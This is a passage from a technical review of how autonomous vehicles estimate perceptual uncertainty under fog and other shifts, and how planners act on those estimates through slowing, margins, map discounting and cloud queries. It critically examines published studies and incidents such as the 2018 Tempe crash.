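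A path can also deviate from the original plan without being an error. Heavy fog changed almost half of the paths by more than the threshold, but their average distance from the human driver's path grew by only 9 centimetres, so some of the new paths must have been about as good as the old ones, or better. The AUROC therefore measures how well a changed explanation predicts a changed plan, and it could be lower for predicting actual errors.

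The monitor can't yet run in a car, because it needs the explanation the model would have given without the fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from successive moments instead, or training a small network to recognise suspicious ones, but they tested neither idea in their study. They also didn't compare the signal with any other, such as the spread between several sampled paths or a direct measure of image noise, so it is unknown whether the signal works better than simpler warnings.

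### Five detectors and a stop sign

Measuring disagreement between detectors doesn't require an undamaged reference image. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used five detectors trained on COCO: two versions of YOLO and three relatives of DETR. As a simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph, the researchers recorded the mean and standard deviation of the five detectors' scores, counting any score below 0.2 as zero. A run passed if the mean reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stayed above 0.75.

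A first set of 972 simulated scenarios varied cloud, rain, fog, the position of the sun and what blocked the view. Fog and low light had the greatest effect. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added more extreme weather and altered signs. In many of the difficult cases the study presents, the detectors disagreed widely as the car came closer, which would have been a reasonable warning.

When all the detectors failed together, the standard deviation of their scores did not reveal the failure. In one clear-weather scenario, the researchers changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. The average score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 when the car was 32 metres away. The standard deviation also shrank, because the detectors now consistently rated the sign as probably absent.

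This follows from the arithmetic. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of *μ*, the standard deviation can't exceed

√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)).

Disagreement can reach 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but only 0.14 when the average is 0.02. In a scenario that combined an altered sign with dense fog and a low sun, the average at the stopping distance was 0.02, so the disagreement there must have been small, although the study describes it as wide during almost the whole approach.

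The same thing happened on a real road, where a person stood partly in front of a stop sign while a test car approached at 25 mph. The average score was about zero and the detectors agreed from 39 metres away down to the stopping distance of 19 metres. The average did not pass 0.75 until just before the car was 13 metres away, which was too late for a comfortable stop.

The researchers conclude that a low average with a low standard deviation indicates a systemic failure. This rule is sound in a test where the testers know where the sign is. On an ordinary drive, a road without a stop sign produces the same two numbers, so the car can't use the rule without a map or another source of information about the sign.

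The scenario labelled as severe sun glare puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the study elsewhere treats as night, and also alters the sign. The average score rose to about 0.82 at 20 metres and dropped to 0.40 at 17 metres, so detection was unstable, but the instability can't be attributed to glare.

The study reports no calibration error or AUROC, and it doesn't compare disagreement with a single good detector's score. Its two real drives are useful examples of failure but too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

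### The results compared

The table includes two earlier experiments, GroupEnsemble and Ev-YOLO, which also tested detectors outside their training conditions. Most entries in the ranking column are "Not measured", so for many signals it is still unknown whether they can identify the wrong boxes within a foggy scene.

| Signal | Shift | Did calibration hold? | Did ranking hold? | Strength of comparison |
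|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera scores adjusted by density (Beemelmanns and colleagues) | Synthetic: weather, light and blur | No. D-ECE rose from 3.0% to 7.2% | Not measured | Strong: isotonic regression for each class |
| The same signal | Natural: Boston to Singapore | Partly. D-ECE of 3.6%, against 5.1% without density | Not measured | Strong, as above |
| Lidar position variances adjusted by density | Synthetic: weather and sensor faults | No. Coverage error rose from 1.5% to 4.0% | Not measured | Strong: temperature scaling for each class |
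| Scores from a deep ensemble (GroupEnsemble study) | Synthetic: fog on Cityscapes | Partly. D-ECE rose, but less than for a single detector | Not measured | Moderate: dropout and a single detector |
| Entropy of box positions for ranking, class scores for calibration (Ev-YOLO) | Natural: KITTI to adverse weather in MUSES | Low error, partly because of underconfidence | Yes, among reported boxes | Weak for calibration: ordinary detector not recalibrated |
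| Disagreement about a planned path (Filos and colleagues) | Simulated: new road layouts | Not measured | Useful before crashes, but no AUROC | Weak: likelihood from a single network |
| Changed explanation (Priyadershi and Frtunikj) | Synthetic: noise, light and fog | Not measured | Weakened. AUROC for changed plans of 0.864 in light fog and 0.749 in heavy fog | None |
| Disagreement among five detectors (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*) | Simulated weather and altered signs, plus two real drives | Not measured | Not measured, but the signal vanished when all the detectors missed the sign | None |
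| Internal features of a planner (Advani and colleagues) | None | Not measured | Untested under shift. AUROC of 0.868 on standard data, against 0.924 for outside information | Strong: planned path, vehicle motion and command |

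## What the car does with the estimate

An uncertainty estimate can prevent a crash only if the car drives differently because of it. The car can slow down, keep a wider distance, give less weight to a doubtful observation or obtain more information. Each response has a drawback, such as lost time or a sudden stop in front of other traffic, so the planner needs a rule for when the estimate justifies a response.

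### The case for passing uncertainty on

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued that uncertainty should be passed through the whole pipeline, from perception to control, because errors that are tolerable in each component can together cause a disaster. They cited the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in which perception confused the white side of a trailer with the bright sky and passed the mistake on to motion planning. They proposed that every component should accept a probability distribution as input and output another. Robotics researchers had long worked with probabilistic outputs but had explored probabilistic inputs much less.

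Their example is an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path. Perception finds the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction stage has no reason to expect a turn. Suppose it instead passes on a probability of 0.3 that the indicator is flashing, and that drivers turn in 90% of cases with a flashing indicator and 5% without one. The probability of a turn is then

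0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.31,

which is high enough for the planner to prepare to brake, although "no turn" is still the best guess.

The example is hypothetical, and it works only if the perception system assigns a substantial probability to the indicator it missed. With a probability of 0.01, the result is 0.06, almost the same as for a car with no indicator on, so passing on an overconfident estimate achieves very little. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that existing approximations can understate uncertainty by assuming too much independence, and that it can be hard to tell whether developers should improve the estimate or the model itself. They want the same Bayesian methods in every component, partly because uncertainties from other techniques, such as ensembles, can't necessarily be combined meaningfully. The planners described below are much less ambitious, and most use only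 one or two kinds of uncertainty.

### Slowing down

A cautious driver in fog drives slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road. For a car with a delay of *t* before braking and a deceleration of *a*, the speed *v* should satisfy

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *D*,

where *D* is the distance at which the car can rely on its detector. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a *D* of 40 metres allows 43 mph and a *D* of 20 metres allows 29 mph. This rule protects even a pedestrian whom the detector hasn't found yet, but the car has to know *D* for the current conditions.

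The random-set network that Manchingal and colleagues installed in a racing car controls speed more directly. It sorts the track ahead into seven classes, from a hard left turn through straight to a hard right, while other software maps the traffic cones and plans the path. The controller then scales the requested speed by the entropy of the classification:

| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
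|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Full stop |

The maximum entropy for seven classes is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, so these thresholds are all close to it. If the network were evenly split between a hard left, an easy left, straight and an easy right, its output would have an entropy of 2 bits, and the car would continue at full speed.

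Entropy also doesn't measure how much the classes differ. When the network misclassified a hard right turn as an easy left in the test images, the average entropy was 2.31, which corresponds to 80% of the requested speed. When it misclassified a hard right as a medium right, the average was 2.45, or 60% of the requested speed. The car would therefore slow down more for the less serious mistake. There were only 184 test images, so these averages may come from very few cases.

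On an ordinary course, the car stayed close to the requested speed for about 35 seconds, then slowed in some of the more complex sections and nearly stopped a few times. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed much more and for longer. The entropy therefore rose on the strange course and the car slowed in response, which few other studies have shown on a real vehicle. Manchingal and colleagues describe the result as safer driving, but they report only speed traces, not lap times or how often the car left the track, so it is unclear what the slowdowns achieved.

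A car that has come to a full stop can also have trouble starting again. Its camera keeps recording the same ambiguous scene, so the entropy may stay above 2.6 until a person intervenes.

### Keeping a wider margin

A chance constraint sets a minimum probability that the car avoids a collision. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, write it as

*P*(distance between *τ*(*t*) and *O* > 0 at all times *t*) ≥ *η*,

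where *τ* is the planned path, *O* is the region the object really occupies and *η* is the required probability. Calculating this for every possible path would take too long in a moving car, so they enlarge the objects instead. If Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the errors in an object's horizontal position, the margin *r* is the smallest distance for which

*P*(max(|Δ*x*|, |Δ*y*|) ≤ *r*) ≥ *η*.

The planner adds *r* to every side of the detected box and treats the larger box as solid.

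Suppose both errors are independent and normally distributed with a *σ* of 0.5 metres. For an *η* of 0.95, the margin *r* is 2.24*σ*, or 1.12 metres. The pedestrian beside the van stands 0.4 metres outside the lane, so a car two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane leaves a gap of 1.15 metres and can just pass. With an *η* of 0.99, the margin is 1.40 metres and the car has to move over by 0.25 metres. If fog doubles *σ* to one metre, even the 95% margin is 2.24 metres. The car would then have to leave its lane to pass, and wait if there is oncoming traffic.

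This margin is cautious in one respect, because the car passes on only one side of the pedestrian and an error in the other direction does no harm. If *σ* is correct, there is a 1.3% chance that the pedestrian is in the way of a car at the edge of the 95% margin. If the real errors are twice as large as *σ* implies, the chance rises to 13%, so the margin depends heavily on good calibration. The constraint also applies to each object separately. If the car has a probability of exactly 0.95 of avoiding each of ten objects, and the errors are independent, its probability of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

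Chen and colleagues checked their detector's *σ* on KITTI by grouping boxes by uncertainty. The average position error, measured as one minus the overlap seen from above, rose from 0.13 in the most certain group to 0.49 in the least certain. So *σ* ranked the boxes reasonably on familiar data, but the constraint depends on how often the true position falls within the margin, which they don't report.

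### Discounting doubtful parts of the map

A planner can also use a doubtful observation but let it count for less. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, do this with a bird's-eye-view map built from cameras alone. Their network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each class score of every map pixel. The software draws random scores from these distributions and averages the resulting probabilities, which tends to pull uncertain pixels towards the middle. If *p* is the averaged probability that a pixel is drivable and *H* is the entropy of *p* in bits, the pixel's safety score is

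*S* = *p*(1 − *H*) + 0.5*H*.

A *p* of 0.99 gives 0.95, a *p* of 0.9 gives 0.71 and a *p* of 0.6 gives 0.50, so doubtful pixels end up near the neutral value. The planner generates several candidate paths and weights each by the lowest score along it.

*S* always rises with *p*, so comparing two paths by their worst pixels gives the same result whether the planner uses *S* or *p*. The formula only changes how much weight the map gets relative to the planner's other preferences. The network's uncertainty enters earlier, in the averaging that produces *p*.

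Ryu and colleagues tested several versions on difficult and safety-critical scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real driving. The score combines safety, progress and comfort, and human drivers reach 89.7:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera network alone | 59.7 |
| With the drivable-area map | 66.6 |
| With the map and its uncertainty | 69.2 |
| With the map and a lane-following rule | 67.8 |
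| With the map, its uncertainty and the lane-following rule | 69.7 |

The map accounted for most of the gain. Its uncertainty added 2.6 points without the lane-following rule and 2.0 with it, which is still a useful improvement in hard scenes. The added caution slightly slowed the car. With the lane-following rule, using uncertainty lowered the progress score from 84.8 to 83.3. NAVSIM's evaluation is non-reactive, meaning other road users don't respond to the car, so it can't show, for instance, whether a driver behind would cope with an unexpected stop.

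Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, reject doubtful paths completely. Their network predicts points along the edges of the road and gives each coordinate a spread *b*, using a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. For a path that passes at distance *d* from a predicted edge, the negative log-likelihood in one dimension is

ln(2*b*) + *d*/*b*.

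A low value means the edge could well be where the car would drive. The planner sets a path's score to zero if the value for that path falls below a threshold.

For a path one metre from the predicted edge, the formula's value falls from 8.4 to 2.0 as *b* increases from 0.1 to 0.5 metres, so the path rightly counts as riskier when the edge is less certain. But if *b* is 10 metres, the value rises to 3.1, so a path beside an edge whose position is almost unknown counts as safer than one beside an edge known to within about half a metre. If the selection step uses the formula in this form, it could fail when the map is least certain.

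The researchers added their method in stages to VAD, a planner that works from camera images, and tested it on nuScenes:

| Version | Collision rate | Rate of leaving the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Original VAD | 0.23% | 1.39% |
| Map with uncertainty estimates | 0.25% | 1.01% |
| Estimates also used in prediction and planning | 0.19% | 1.06% |
| Paths also checked for collisions | 0.18% | 1.06% |
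| Paths checked for collisions and uncertain edges | 0.17% | 0.80% |

Collisions fell only in the version where the planner used the uncertainty estimates. That version also let the planner choose between several candidate paths, which may explain part of the improvement. The clearest evidence that the estimates help is in the last row, where rejecting paths near uncertain edges cut the rate of leaving the drivable area by a quarter. These rates come from comparing planned paths with recordings, and the car never drove the planned paths.

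### Asking for more information

Chen and colleagues also let the car send an image to a larger vision model in the cloud. The result takes time and the connection has limited capacity, so the car should send an image only if the result could improve its plan. Even high uncertainty about a strange shape on the far pavement may not affect the path, but half a metre of uncertainty about a box at the edge of the lane can determine whether the car may pass.

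The software measures this by planning several times. It first finds the cost *J* of the best path in a conservative version of the scene. The cost rises with deviations from the route, strong steering or braking, and abrupt changes in either. The software then moves the detected objects around at random, according to their position uncertainty, and plans a path for each new scene. The expected planning gain (EPG) is the average of

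(*J*_conservative − *J*_scene) / *J*_conservative.

If the cost drops from 10 to 6 in half of the scenes and stays at 10 in the rest, the EPG is 0.2. The car sends a request if the EPG, minus penalties for the request and for the expected delay, exceeds a threshold and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the object.

Scenes in which the cost rises reduce the EPG. Suppose the cost falls from 10 to 6 in half of the scenes but rises to 14 in the other half, because the object turns out to block the road. The EPG is then zero, although the answer would matter in both cases. The conservative starting scene should make such increases rare. Still, the EPG seems more useful for correcting needless caution than for finding danger. A pedestrian the detector missed can't trigger a request, because none of the simulated scenes include that pedestrian.

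In tests in the CARLA simulator, the researchers varied the number of objects on the route that the car's own detector had not trained on. The table gives the average time in seconds for successful drives:

| | No unknown objects | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests, unknown objects treated as obstacles | 42.5 | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| Requests at fixed intervals | 42.3 | 44.0 | 47.6 |
| Requests based on EPG | 43.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 |

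EPG was the fastest of the three only in the scenario with two unknown objects, where it also had the highest success rate, close to 100%. In a faster drive on the same route with four unknown objects, EPG needed two requests, while requesting at fixed intervals took four.

Neither comparison tests the paper's main claim, that effects on the path are a better trigger than perceptual uncertainty. Testing it would require a third car that sends a request whenever its detector's uncertainty is high. The cloud model had also trained on every type of object in the simulation, including those unknown to the car, whereas on a real road some objects would be unknown to both. The car's detector assigned a low score to only 61% of the unknown objects in the test set, so it treated the other 39% as familiar.

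Another vehicle may have a clear view of the pedestrian behind the van. *UNCAP* (2025) proposes that cars exchange short messages in everyday language, including the sender's uncertainty, so that the receiver can choose which messages to use. To choose well, the receiver needs estimates that are comparable across cars. If a confidence of 0.8 is right 80% of the time in one manufacturer's cars but only 60% in another's, the receiver could favour the wrong message.

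### Do better estimates lead to better plans?

Toyota Research Institute's *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024) compares two combinations of prediction and planning software that incorporate uncertainty to different degrees. On a large set of real driving data, one made measurably better predictions, but their motion plans differed only slightly.

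A simple threshold can explain such a result. If a planner brakes whenever the probability that a pedestrian will step out exceeds 0.05, it brakes for forecasts of both 0.3 and 0.6, even if one of them is badly calibrated. The difference matters only if the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Such cases may be rare in ordinary driving but include most of the dangerous ones, so calibration could still matter even if plans are similar on average.

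Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, avoided the problem of poor estimates by giving the planner perfect information about its perceptual uncertainty. Their agent, a network that learns by trial and error from rewards, drives 150 metres along a straight road in the CARLA simulator. It can only accelerate or brake, and two cars ahead of it slow down periodically. The agent receives a small map of the road, from which the researchers sometimes erase one or more of the other cars. One version of the agent also receives a code that identifies exactly which cars are missing, and another does not.

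An agent trained only on correct maps always hit the car ahead once that car disappeared from its map. Agents that had trained with erased cars drove more cautiously. The main test switched at random between correct and altered maps over 60 attempts:

| | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reached the end | 58% | 33% |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
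| Average distance to the car ahead | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average distance travelled | 133 m | 116 m |
| Average length of an attempt, in time steps | 3,818 | 2,516 |

The informed agent adapted to the situation, as Grabowsky and colleagues conclude. In one recorded drive, it moved closer to the car ahead when the code indicated that only the car behind was missing, and dropped back when the car ahead was missing. They also conclude that it generally finishes faster while accounting for risks, but it reached the end of the route much less often, and its attempts were shorter partly because a collision ends an attempt early. An attempt can last 7,500 steps and its attempts averaged 2,516, so at least half of its 40 failures must have ended before the time limit, probably in collisions.

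More information can't make the best possible driver worse, because a driver can always ignore it. The informed agent's poor result must therefore come from the way it learned, perhaps because two million training steps were too few. It also earned 16% less reward than the uninformed agent, although training was meant to maximise the reward. The experiment shows that a planner can respond to uncertainty without driving better, even when the information is perfect, and a real estimate would add errors.

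### The cost of needless braking

Suppose a collision costs *C*, braking costs *B* and braking always prevents the collision. The car should brake if the probability of a collision satisfies

*p* > *B* / *C*.

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as braking, the threshold is 0.001, and 999 of every 1,000 stops made at that probability are unnecessary. This can be the right policy if *B* includes all the drawbacks of braking, such as the risk that the car behind hits it and the chance that annoyed owners switch the system off. *B* is much smaller for easing off than for an emergency stop, so a probability of 0.01 may justify slowing from 30 to 25 mph but not full braking.

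A very sensitive monitor is of little use even if the car only slows gently in response to its warnings. If the lidar monitor TRIM were set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, a car that slowed for every warning would drive slowly 79% of the time. A lower speed limit would achieve nearly the same without a monitor.

Treating every doubtful object as an obstacle can also cause delays and failures. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two unknown objects added 13 seconds to a 42-second drive when the car made no requests. At a simulated crossroads with a doghouse and a moving Cybertruck, both unknown to the car's detector, the same policy left the planner without a usable path, and the car failed every time.

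An uncertainty estimate can also prevent needless braking, as it did for parked cars in the road tests by Schröder and colleagues. A planner that uses the estimate only as a reason to slow down loses this benefit.

### Public roads

Before the fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, Uber's developers had tried to limit needless braking. According to the NTSB's investigation, when the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The delay reduced the harm from false alarms, but in a real emergency, a car at 40 mph would travel 18 metres during that second.

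The investigation is unusually informative because it made the software's successive classifications public. The repeated changes of class were evidence of uncertainty, whatever scores the network gave each class. A planner could have slowed the car in response, but the public record shows that the software did not use this signal.

For most incidents on public roads, nobody outside the company can tell. Companies seldom publish their cars' internal signals, and an uncertainty estimate that stayed low has the same visible result as one that the planner ignored. Suppose a car enters thick fog at full speed and hits a stopped vehicle:

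| What happened in the software | What a witness would see | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty stayed low | The car doesn't slow down | The estimate |
| Uncertainty rose, but the planner didn't use it | The car doesn't slow down | The planning rule |
| Uncertainty rose too late | The car brakes just before impact or not at all | The speed of the estimate, or the car's speed in fog |

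Priyadershi and Frtunikj observed confident explanations in heavy simulated fog. These explanations are an example of the first row, but the researchers could observe them only because they had access to the model's output.

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD, which has not yet established a defect, involves the same ambiguity. In those crashes the system lost track of vehicles or never detected them, but that doesn't show whether any internal measure of visibility had changed. Tesla's answers to the agency's July 2026 information request could settle this. The fault would lie in the response if confidence scores fell well before a crash and the alert came late or not at all, and in the estimate if the scores stayed high.

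The 2026 recalls by Waymo over flooding and by Zoox over smoke raise a similar question about whether perception or planning failed. A car can drive into deep water because its network confidently labels the surface as road, or because its planner has no rule for an unidentified surface. Keeping cars away from deep water would work in both cases, so the cause could not be inferred from a successful remedy either.

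Crash reports and recalls also leave out drives on which the uncertainty estimate helped. When a car slows for a grey shape beside a van, the shape may be a pedestrian who then steps out safely or a bin that posed no danger. Neither case leaves a crash to investigate. To find out how often each happens, regulators would need uncertainty estimates and planned speeds from ordinary drives as well as crashes, recorded under the same conditions.
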